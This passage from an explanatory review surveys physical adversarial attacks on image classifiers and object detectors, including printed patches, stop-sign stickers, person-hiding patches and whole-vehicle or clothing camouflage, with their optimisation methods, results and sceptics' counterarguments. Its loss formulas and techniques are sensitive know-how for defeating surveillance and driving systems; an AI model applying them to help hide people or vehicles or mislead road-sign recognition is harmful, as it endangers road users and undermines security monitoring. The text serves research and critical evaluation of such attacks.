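| From the front, in good light | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| From the side | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| In dim light | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Average | 0.35 | −2.31 | 0.50 | −0.71 |

An attack optimised only for the front view would select A. EOT selects B, which is less effective from the front but may still produce the wrong label under all three conditions. The logarithm further favours B because it heavily penalises any view in which the pattern almost completely fails.

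The optimiser averages gradients in the same way. Suppose brightening one dot of the pattern changes the log probability at a rate of +4 in the first view, −3 in the second and −4 in the third. An attack on the first view alone would brighten the dot, but the average is −1, so EOT darkens it. The program can't evaluate every possible view, so it draws a new random sample at each step. For a solid object, it also has to trace the gradient back through the rendering software. This is manageable because, once the pose and the light are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface.

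Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a turtle and a baseball that they had 3D-printed in colour. They included lighting, camera noise and printing errors in the simulated conditions, so the pattern had to tolerate inaccurate colours. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle, a target chosen at random, in 82% of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. It gave another wrong label in 16% and the correct label in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% of its photographs and a baseball in 10%. It always classified copies with ordinary colours correctly.

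The turtle showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a model. But the attackers had full access to the one classifier they tested. Their simulated camera distances also varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the experiment was not designed for an object that shrinks to a few pixels. EOT does not guarantee that a pattern will work outside the chosen conditions, and covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible pattern.

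The turtle's pattern fitted only that turtle. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) extended the average to many photographs and many positions within each, and optimised a round sticker that makes a classifier label an image "toaster" wherever the sticker appears in it. When the sticker was placed on a table with a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster". They point out that one person could compute such a patch without knowing the scene in which it would be used, then publish it for anyone to print. They also made versions disguised as tie-dye with a peace sign, and argued that people who noticed a patch might take it for art.

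The researchers computed one version of the patch on five ImageNet classifiers at once and another on four, then tested the second version on the fifth. Both worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, so the computed pattern did more than add a toaster to the scene. But they measured this by inserting the patches into images digitally, at 400 random placements for each patch size. They demonstrated the printed patch but reported no success rate for it. A third-party phone app gave the wrong answer only when the patch filled a large part of the picture, perhaps because they had not optimised the colours for printing.

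The toaster patch also relies on classifiers giving the whole image one label, which tends to be that of the most striking thing in it. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch lay but still find the other objects, so the patch wouldn't hide the banana.

### Stop signs and pedestrians

Comiter's tape example comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign while people saw only graffiti. Their method, robust physical perturbations (RP2), minimises the average loss for the chosen wrong label, plus the non-printability score and a penalty on the size of the change. The average covers both simulated changes and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation alone may miss some physical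 effects. A mask confines the pattern to selected parts of the sign. The researchers chose those parts by first computing a perturbation for the whole surface, with a penalty that favours a few strong changes, and seeing where the changes were concentrated.

They tested the result on two classifiers they had trained themselves. One covered 17 American signs and the other German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet away, approached at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and had recognised the unaltered sign from the same position.

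| Alteration | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The drive-by column is the most important result for the threat case in this early work. A car could correct occasional errors by classifying many frames and taking a majority vote, but this would not help if nearly 85% of the frames carried the same wrong label. Contrary to expectation, the graffiti words produced the wrong speed limit at every position from 15 feet outwards and failed only at closer positions. Some successes were narrow, though. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier scored the sign with black and white stickers 0.37 for "speed limit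 45" and 0.31 for "stop".

The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it as it did in the photographs used to compute the attack. With looser, partly random crops, the classifiers gave the attackers' chosen label in an average of 70% and 60% of cases, though they still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100%. In a car, a detector would have to find the sign first, and critics soon objected that detectors were not fooled. The group's later attack on the detector YOLOv2 partly answered this objection.

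People are a harder subject than stop signs because their clothes, builds and poses differ. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body to escape YOLOv2. They ran the detector on a set of pedestrian photographs, pasted the current patch onto each person it found, and varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random. The optimiser then changed the patch to lower

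*L* = *α* · NPS + *β* · TV + *L*ₒᵦⱼ

where *L*ₒᵦⱼ is the highest objectness score in the image, and *α* and *β* weight the two penalties. They also tried lowering the score for "person", alone or multiplied by objectness. One of the resulting patches came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness alone worked best, as the share of people still detected at a threshold of 0.4 shows:

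| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower both scores together | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% by construction, because the detector had supplied the list of people. The noise patch is a control of the same size as the computed pattern. Covering part of the body reduced detection by about 13 percentage points, and the computed pattern reduced it by another 61. Few of the early experiments separate these two effects so clearly.

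All of these figures come from patches pasted into stored photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy and found that it worked "quite well", but they did not report how often. The patch had to sit near the centre of the body, where the program had placed it during optimisation. It did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design. Thys and colleagues expected that a T-shirt could eventually have the same effect, and other groups have since tried printed clothing and patterns that cover the whole surface of a car.

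### Newer signs, newer models

The exact numbers in these results are out of date. Researchers have since replaced Inception v3, VGG16 and YOLOv2 with better models, and Eykholt's classifier for American signs had only three convolutional layers. A success rate of 84.8% against that network is weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a detector such as YOLO26. But methods such as EOT, the non-printability score and penalties on unnatural patterns remain in use, and recent work concentrates on making the patterns harder for people to notice.

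Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, start from the objection that drivers look at the number or arrow on a road sign, so someone would notice a sticker there and have it removed. The sticker has to stay up for a long time before the right car comes past. They therefore move the pattern to the rim of the sign. A segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object in a picture, finds the edge of the sign, and a second network generates a pattern to fit it. They train this network both to make the classifier answer wrongly and to match the colours, texture and level of fine detail of the surrounding sign.

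They tested the method on four designs of sign-recognition network and report a best-case success rate of 90%. They also photographed printed patterns outside the laboratory from several distances and angles and found that the effect held. In the abstract, they call the attack's transfer between models "outstanding", but they say only that it keeps some of this ability when the patterns are printed. The models they describe are classifiers, so these tests don't measure the pattern's effect on the earlier step of finding the sign.

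Research on physical attacks also extends beyond ordinary cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling* (2026) studies attacks on systems that detect people by their heat, against which printed colours alone would be of little use.

### Price, access and a shared weakness

The materials are cheap, as claimed. A pair of frames cost less than 25 cents, Kurakin and colleagues used an office printer, and tape costs less per sign than Comiter's $1.50 if it covers several signs. Computing and testing a pattern takes more effort, but one skilled person can do that once and share the file. Others can then put up the finished pattern without knowing anything about machine learning.

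An attacker does not have to break into the victim's computer. Sharif's group changed what they wore, and Eykholt's group changed a sign. But the main results in all six demonstrations relied on knowing a model's weights, and the weights used in a car or security system may be secret. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's model, though they didn't try it. Sharif and colleagues report that they impersonated people to a commercial face-recognition system without knowing its internals. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle where an operator installs a published detector.

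Comiter's remaining claim, that the weakness is common to many models, can mean two things. The first is that an attacker who knows a model can find a pattern that fools it. The demonstrations support this for object classifiers, face recognition, sign classifiers and a person detector, all attacked with much the same mathematics. The second is that a single pattern fools many models, including ones the attacker has never examined. The early evidence for this is mixed. Brown's patch worked on a classifier that wasn't used to compute it, but Thys's patch largely failed on Faster R-CNN. Comiter's terrorist needs one pattern that works on many models, because he doesn't know which car will reach the junction next.

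## Camouflage and repainting computed against a model

Thys and colleagues' patch hides a person only while it faces the camera. A flat pattern seen from an angle *θ* shrinks to cos *θ* of its full width, so it appears half as wide at 60 degrees and disappears at 90. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the drop in effectiveness on a simulated person. AdvReal, a recent patch, hid the person in 80.8% of views from the front but only 46.6% from the side. A random camouflage pattern covering all the clothes did slightly better from the side, at 49.3%.

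Camouflage attacks usually cover the whole surface. When Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvReal pattern over all the figure's clothes, its success rate against YOLOv5 rose from 72.5% to 97.2%, and the rate for Thys's patch rose from 12.6% to 62.1%. Random camouflage over the same area reached only 12.8%, so coverage alone does not explain the gains.

A pattern for a whole car has to work from every side, and it bends around the bonnet, doors and roof. Optimising it takes thousands of steps, and nobody can repaint and photograph a car that often. Researchers therefore compute the pattern on a 3D model and print only the final version.

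### From paint to confidence score and back

The 3D model has two parts. The mesh *M* describes the car's shape as a net of small triangles. The texture *T* is a flat image that wraps around the mesh, and a set of coordinates called the UV map links each point on the surface to a point in the flat image. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe the process as follows, with *φ* for the position of the camera:

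1. The renderer *R* works out which texture point each camera pixel sees: *UV*(*φ*) = *R*(*M*, *φ*).
2. The program reads the colours at those points, which gives a picture of the car: *I*_car = sample(*T*, *UV*(*φ*)).
3. It pastes the car onto a background *B*, using a mask *S* that is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere: *I* = *S* · *I*_car + (1 − *S*) · *B*.
4. The detector processes *I*, and the optimiser changes *T* to reduce a loss that is low when the detector fails to find the car.

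The last step requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the texture, so the renderer has to be differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how much each pixel changes when a texture point changes. Suppose a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture point and 30% from the next, and brightening the pixel lowers the detector's confidence at a rate of 2. Brightening the first point then lowers the confidence at a rate of 1.4, and brightening the second lowers it at 0.6. Backpropagation combines these rates over all the pixels, working back from the detector's score through the picture to the texture.

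A common loss is the detector's "car" confidence for the candidate box that most overlaps the car's true position. The optimiser repeats this calculation with new camera positions and backgrounds and averages the results, which is EOT applied to a whole vehicle. Liang and colleagues used 20,000 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### What each new method was for

The first researchers to try this had no gradient, because their simulators returned only a finished picture. According to Lou, Liang and colleagues in *R-PGA* (2026), CAMOU trained a neural network to imitate the renderer and computed the gradient through that network. Another group used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient because it tries many patterns and recombines the best ones. Researchers later replaced both approaches with renderers that supply the gradient directly.

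Universal physical camouflage (UPC) followed in 2020, with a pattern designed not to depend on a particular object. The pattern was computed against a detector of the R-CNN family and then tested on other detectors. Dual attention suppression (DAS, 2021) produces a pattern that is meant to be less conspicuous to people. The pattern also draws the model's attention, a map of the image regions that contribute most to its answer, away from the car.

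FCA (full-coverage camouflage attack, 2022) extended the pattern over the car's whole painted surface, so that enough of it stays visible when the car is partly hidden or far away. DTA, from the same year, used a trained network to add shadows and other effects of the scene to the texture, which a simple renderer would show as evenly lit. Its successor ACTIVE (2023) projected the texture onto the surface from three perpendicular directions (tri-planar mapping) instead of relying on one car's UV map, so the same pattern fits other vehicles. RAUCA (2024) added weather and changing light to the simulation.

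Liang and colleagues found two faults in the optimisation itself. The first is that a distant view changes the texture only in scattered dots, while a close view changes it densely. If a door is 1,000 texture points wide but only 100 pixels wide in the picture, and each pixel samples one point, nine in ten points along that width get no gradient. The researchers addressed this by copying each sampled point's gradient to its unsampled neighbours within a set radius. On YOLOv3, this alone reduced the car's AP from 11.75% to 3.45%.

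The second fault is that gradients from different views can partly cancel. Suppose the gradient for two texture points is (3, 0) from the front and (−2, 1) from the side. The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the side view cancels most of the front view's contribution. Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, hardest first, and remove from each later gradient its component along the earlier ones. If the front view is harder, the side gradient becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (1.5, 0.5). The front view keeps its full contribution, but the side view no longer affects the first point. With both remedies, the AP fell to 2.16%.

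### Cars built from photographs

Lou and colleagues object that simulators like CARLA look too little like the world. They replace the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of rebuilding an object from ordinary photographs. The object becomes a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. Each has a centre *μ*, an opacity, a colour, and a matrix *Σ* that sets its size and direction, and its density at a point *x* is

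*g*(*x*) = exp( −½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) )

To draw a view, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that overlap. The process is fast and differentiable, so an optimiser can change the blobs' colours.

In the standard version, the colour of a blob changes with the viewing angle, because the photographs also recorded highlights and reflections. An optimiser can then give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no paint can reproduce. Lou and colleagues therefore store the surface's own colour (its albedo) separately from its roughness, its metallic shine and the light that falls on it. The optimiser may change only the albedo, and the program can light the same car for noon or dusk.

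They also replaced the even sampling of EOT. On heatmaps of three earlier patterns, the views in which the detector still found the car clustered at similar angles, probably because of the car's shape and its unpainted parts. Their program keeps a running difficulty score *sᵢ* for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and chooses the next one with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*sᵢ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*/*τ*)

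With *τ* = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the method picks the hardest combination 67% of the time and the easiest 9%, so the pattern improves mainly where it is weakest. If the scores equal the current losses, the optimiser is in effect minimising *τ* log Σ exp(*sᵢ*/*τ*), which is 2.41 in this example, closer to the worst loss of 2 than to the average of 1.

The table shows YOLOv3's AP, in per cent, under each method. Both groups used this detector to compute their patterns. A lower AP means a stronger attack, and a dash means the group reported no result.

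| Pattern | Liang and colleagues, simulated car | Lou and colleagues, simulated car | Lou and colleagues, 1:24 scale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 90.2 | 52.5 | 91.3 |
| DAS | 86.8 | – | – |
| FCA | 52.6 | 49.8 | – |
| DTA | 54.5 | 34.6 | 83.3 |
| ACTIVE | 32.2 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| RAUCA | 13.2 | 18.7 | – |
| RAUCA-E2E, a later version | – | 11.2 | 34.5 |
| Gradient calibration | 2.2 | 12.1 | 56.2 |
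| R-PGA | – | 2.3 | 28.4 |

The two simulated columns are not comparable. Lou and colleagues included fog, darkness and views from straight above, and the detector often missed the original car in those pictures. FCA looks like a strong attack in the first column and has almost no effect in the second. Each group's method also ranks first in its own test. Gradient calibration scores 2.2% in the paper that introduced it and 12.1% in the later one, although three researchers worked on both papers.

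Gradient calibration was well ahead of ACTIVE in both simulations but far behind it on the scale-model car. Lou and colleagues name RAUCA-E2E as the closest rival to R-PGA in that test, 6.1 points behind, but in their own figures ACTIVE is 4.4 points behind. They photographed the car from 20 to 50 centimetres, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. Liang and colleagues' "real-world" test also used a 1:24 model. Neither group covered a full-size car, whereas Di and colleagues did.

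The patterns are also weaker at street level than their averages suggest. From 60 degrees above, YOLOv3's AP on Liang and colleagues' original car was already only 45.3%, which left little for a pattern to reduce. At the car's own height, FCA lowered the AP only from 97.6% to 93.4%, RAUCA lowered it to 38.7%, about three times its average, and gradient calibration lowered it to 12.5%. Liang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the tyres, which are plainly visible from the side and which no pattern covers. A camera in another car mostly has this side view, where the patterns work worst, while a drone views the painted surfaces from above.

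### Repainting the photograph

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint vehicles in real photographs, without a 3D model. An add-on called ControlNet keeps the repainted vehicle close to its original shape.

The generator learns in two stages. The first stage uses no detector. It trains the generator to give the vehicle the style of a reference area while preserving the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, which carries most of its visible structure. The reference is either the vehicle's immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as sky for an aeroplane. The second stage adds a loss that falls when the detector treats the vehicle as background. Another term keeps the colours close to those of the first stage, because the generator otherwise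 shifts them to fool the detector.

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 85.6% to 15.0% when vehicles took on the style of their surroundings. This drop combines the effect of the attack with any effect of the style itself, since a boat that looks like water may be harder to detect even without an attack. The images from the first stage have the same style without the attack, so they would be the right control.

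The method also doesn't meet the main requirement of a real coat of paint, which is that the pattern stay the same from one view to the next. It makes a separate pattern for each photograph, and nothing makes the left side of a car in one picture match the left side in another. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model shape or viewpoint. For their physical test, they projected the edited images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them again. The detector's confidence dropped clearly, but a projector, unlike paint, can change the pattern for each view. The results suggest that natural-looking surfaces can fool a detector in a given picture, but they don't show that one such surface would do so from all sides.

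### Clothes that bend

Clothing has to work from all sides, like car paint, but it also folds and stretches. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), the makers of the adversarial T-shirt, published in 2020, accounted for this by warping the pattern during optimisation. They used a thin plate spline, a formula that moves chosen points to new positions and bends the rest of the image as smoothly as possible. This steers the optimiser towards patterns that still work when the fabric creases. The T-shirt left most of the body uncovered, and later groups turned to patterns for whole outfits.

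Wang and colleagues build AdvTiles from 76 small squares of camouflage whose edges are designed to match. The optimiser adjusts the shapes inside each tile and chooses where each tile goes. Each place on the shirt holds either one tile or another, so this choice has no gradient. The program therefore adds some random noise, to give other tiles a chance, and then assigns each tile a share, for example 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three candidates. Only the tile with the largest share appears in the picture, but the program computes the gradient as if all three had been blended in those proportions. If the second tile would hide the wearer better, its share grows until it replaces the first. The figure wearing the clothes is made of Gaussian blobs, and the optimiser may repaint only its shirt and trousers.

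AdvTiles had a reported average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. Against YOLOv5 it was 97.5%, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage and 73.6% for AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage pattern. These success rates are miss rates, so they include people whom the detector would have missed in any clothes, and the random pattern gives a rough estimate of how many. At 3 metres, AdvTiles succeeded in 95.9% of the simulated images and random camouflage in 16.8%. At 9 metres, the figures were 60.8% and 32.2%, so the advantage of computing the pattern fell from 79 percentage points to 29.

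The group also had the clothes made. When worn, they succeeded more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This was a full-size test with a suitable control, which none of the car patterns in the table has had.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, design camouflage against drones, which see people at constantly changing sizes and angles. They train on figures drawn at several scales, and they estimate the lighting in each background and apply it to the figure. Training at several scales mattered most, raising success against Faster R-CNN from 59.0% to 93.0%. Unusually, their loss is the greatest overlap between the person and any box that the detector labels "person" with enough confidence. The confidence threshold is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient, so the loss as written can guide the optimiser only towards moving boxes off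 the person. Yan and colleagues argue that a low score alone is not enough, since an accurate box still reveals where someone is.

A drone then filmed a person in a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and the pattern still worked in many frames. But Yan and colleagues give no result for plain clothes, so we can't tell from their figures how many people the detectors would have missed anyway. Their comparison with rival methods also calls for caution, because AdvCaT scored 73.6% in Wang and colleagues' test on YOLOv5 but between 2% and 16% in Yan and colleagues' test on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8. The two tests used different detectors and poses, and one group may have reproduced its competitor's method more carefully than the other.

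The Voronoi study limits the attacker to colours that an army might actually print. A Voronoi pattern starts from scattered seed points, and each pixel takes the colour of the nearest seed, which produces angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. A hard border between patches has no gradient, so the program blends the colours slightly. With *dᵢ* for the distance from the pixel to seed *i* and *cᵢ* for the colour of that seed,

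colour = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(−*dⱼ*/*τ*)

A very small *τ* keeps the borders nearly sharp. The palette is fixed and the optimiser can only move the 256 seeds, so it controls 512 numbers, whereas a free pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608.

Even so, the patterns worked well on simulated people. With the best palette, the AP of YOLOv10 fell to 26%, compared with 70% for random Voronoi patterns, a well-matched control that covered the same clothes with the same colours and kind of shape. When the researchers kept the optimised shapes but swapped in another palette, the advantage disappeared. Changing one dark green in a woodland palette to a much lighter shade raised the AP by up to 17 points. The effect depends on a particular combination of shapes and colours, so fading or poor printing could weaken it, but nobody has yet printed these patterns for a physical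 test.

The next table lists the main results for edited photographs and clothing. The detector in each row is the one the pattern was computed to fool.

| Pattern | Detector | Test | Without the computed pattern | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing, style of the surroundings | Faster R-CNN | Edited photographs | AP 85.6% (original vehicle) | AP 15.0% |
| Image editing, style of the surroundings | ViTDet | Edited photographs | AP 91.4% (original vehicle) | AP 19.2% |
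| AdvTiles | YOLOv5 | Simulated | 12.8% missed (random camouflage) | 97.5% missed |
| VFACamou | Faster R-CNN | Simulated | Not given | 93.0% missed |
| VFACamou | YOLOv8 | Simulated | Not given | 66.9% missed |
| Voronoi, best palette | YOLOv10 | Simulated | AP 70% (random pattern, same colours) | AP 26% |

The AP for the Voronoi patterns is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This is stricter than the measure used for the vehicles, which would give the Voronoi patterns a higher AP.

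### What people will overlook

People would notice most of these patterns. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to rate how natural simulated cars looked, on a scale where an ordinary painted vehicle would get 10. CAMOU averaged 1.6, FCA 3.1, and LAP, a pattern developed from cartoon images, 5.4. Even a pattern computed only to match the background, with no attack in it, got no more than 6.3.

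In theory, requiring a pattern to look natural can't strengthen an attack, because the best natural-looking pattern can't be stronger than the best pattern overall. For example, DAS took account of human attention and lowered the AP by only 3.4 points in Liang and colleagues' test. But an optimiser rarely finds the best possible pattern, and a well-chosen restriction may weaken the attack very little. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, AdvTiles looked like ordinary camouflage and scored 97.5%, about the same as the 97.2% for the garish AdvReal patch repeated over the whole outfit. Yan and colleagues added a term that pulls the colours towards standard military shades, which raised their measure of colour match from 64% to 75%. They don't report the success rate without the term, so we can't tell whether it weakened the attack.

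"Natural" also has more than one meaning. A pattern that blends into its surroundings looks natural only in that place. Fang and colleagues point out that a moving vehicle would need a new pattern for every background, so they also tried styles typical of a whole scene. In their survey, people judged this version the best match to its reference in 85.3% of cases, ahead of two older methods. However, people were judging the match, and some of the references were odd, so a car in a car park may match a tree very well and still draw attention.

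A pattern can also escape suspicion without blending in. Xie and colleagues give the example of *itasha*, the Japanese fashion for covering cars with anime characters. Such a car is as conspicuous as a prototype in the dazzling wrap that manufacturers use to hide a new design, but it looks like an expression of its owner's taste rather than an obvious attempt at concealment. Eykholt's graffiti and Brown's tie-dye also relied on people taking an odd pattern for something ordinary. A decorative pattern has the practical advantage of not having to match any particular street.

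Xie and colleagues, however, want their pattern to go unnoticed. They start with one that matches the scene and adjust it using a loss with two parts. The first part lowers attention on the car and raises it on the background, using a general-purpose vision network instead of a particular detector. The second part rewards a natural appearance. To measure this, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, rate 5,000 pictures, and trained a smaller network to predict the ratings. When GPT-4o was given detailed instructions and examples, its average scores for seven kinds of pattern had a correlation of 0.93 with the volunteers' scores, up from 0.60 without them. That correlation is based on only seven averages, though, and GPT-4o gave the worst pattern, CAMOU, 3.6 where people gave it 1.6. Because the optimiser can follow the smaller network's gradient, it may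 also find changes that raise the predicted rating without making the pattern look more natural to people, just as it finds changes that lower the detector's confidence but leave the car perfectly visible.

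## The case that the threat is overstated

Sceptics at first doubted that any pattern could keep fooling a car's detector as the car drove towards the pattern. After researchers made such patterns, sceptics questioned whether an attacker could use them under field conditions, and why anyone would bother when simpler methods exist.

### Stop signs from a moving car

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois made the early case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered photographs of 100 stop signs so that the detector YOLO would miss them. The changes could be large, up to 51 brightness steps with FGSM. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres from a car. The table shows the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

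| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved detection at half a metre, and none had any effect at 1.5 metres. The group concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances. But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not lower detection much further. The group also tested 30 signs altered to fool a sign classifier, whose patterns happened to be coarser. On these signs, FGSM cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, so distance does not weaken every pattern.

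In a road test, the researchers fixed printed, altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, though the researchers don't give a count. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames and then identified it correctly. A car could therefore rely on a majority vote over recent frames. The researchers admitted their attack was inefficient because it tried to change all of YOLO's outputs, including the box positions, instead of only the "stop sign" scores. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that fools the detector from most viewpoints. If not, they expected adversarial examples to become a curiosity.

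Eykholt's altered stop signs seemed to be patterns of that kind. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed Eykholt's results to close cropping, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box and rarely centres it exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. It can also use the sign's surroundings as a clue. Lu and his co-authors claimed only that nobody had yet shown a pattern that fools a detector. Eykholt's group had not designed these signs to fool either detector, so the test is weak evidence of how well a purpose-made pattern would do.

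### Patterns made for detectors

Two months later, three of the same researchers published a counterexample. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, although the changes had to be large.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, gave a fuller answer. They attacked all the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes around a sign at once. With *r*₁ to *rₘ* for the regions and *k* for the wrong label, they solved

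minimise the average over simulated views of [ (1/*m*) Σ loss(*rᵢ*, *k*) ] + *c* · ‖*x*′ − *x*‖²

where the last term, weighted by *c*, keeps the altered sign *x*′ close to the original *x*. Non-maximum suppression has no usable gradient, so at each iteration the program ran it first, held the surviving regions fixed, and computed the gradient through the classification alone. The researchers changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters legible.

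They then stood each printed sign beside a real one in a car park and filmed both from a car approaching from about 200 feet away.

| Wrong label the attackers wanted | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. A majority vote across frames cannot correct the result when only one frame in 1,217 is right. However, the comparison sign was not a printout, and the Illinois group had noticed that YOLO detected even unaltered printed signs later than a real one, so printing may explain some of the misses at long range.

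In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt's group designed a poster and a pair of stickers to make YOLOv2 miss a stop sign. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. Faster R-CNN, which the group had not used to design the patterns, missed it in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames in outdoor videos of the same signs. A majority vote across frames would therefore have missed the sign with YOLOv2 but detected it with Faster R-CNN. The group reports no miss rate for an unaltered sign, and it set Faster R-CNN's confidence threshold at a strict 0.8, so some of that detector's misses may have been ordinary errors.

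These results disproved the broad claim that a moving camera protects a detector, but not the sceptics' whole case. Chen's fainter patterns worked in only 13% to 53% of indoor photographs, compared with 73% to 93% for the bold ones. The patterns were also unreliable against other detectors. Six of seven still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the pattern designed to produce any wrong label, although the "person" pattern worked much better against some of them. Chen and colleagues also concede that a safety-critical system probably wouldn't use an off-the-shelf detector that has learned to recognise sports balls. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from one frame to the next makes an attack harder but not impossible.

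### RAND's argument

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and wrote for people concerned with AI in the department. In their scenario, a force called Blue searches for a valuable object with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, while its enemy, Red, tries to hide it. They argue that Red would need to know too much about Blue's model, would have no practical way to deliver the attack, and would have cheaper ways to hide the object. They add that Blue can reduce the risk further by combining its sensors.

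The test of the claim about knowledge used CIFAR-10 and a simple classifier that was right 73% of the time before any attack. Red altered stored images with FGSM, computing the changes on Blue's own model for the first row and on a stand-in model for the others.

| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training images and network design | 10% |
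| Network design only | 15% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised Blue's accuracy by ten percentage points but still left it with a useless classifier, since random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Zhang and colleagues accept that Red can attack without knowing the model, so their claim that the knowledge requirements are high rests on their judgement that Red would struggle to collect suitable images and build a good stand-in model during a real conflict. They may be right. They suggest that CIFAR-10's images are so uniform that Red's stand-in was unusually close to Blue's model. But when they blurred Red's training images to make the two models less alike, Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%.

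They set aside attacks that edit images inside Blue's network, because an intruder who had got that far could do more damage in other ways. This too is a judgement, though a reasonable one. Red is left with patterns on the object itself. These would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, according to an estimate extrapolated from a drone test with much smaller patches.

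They also calculate that Blue would still detect a moving vehicle whose pattern worked in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, it would do so once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough to track the vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. The Illinois sceptics had observed the opposite in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, where they describe ordinary detector errors as quite random and adversarial effects as quite consistent. Chen's single correct frame in 1,217 amounts to one detection in about 51 seconds of film.

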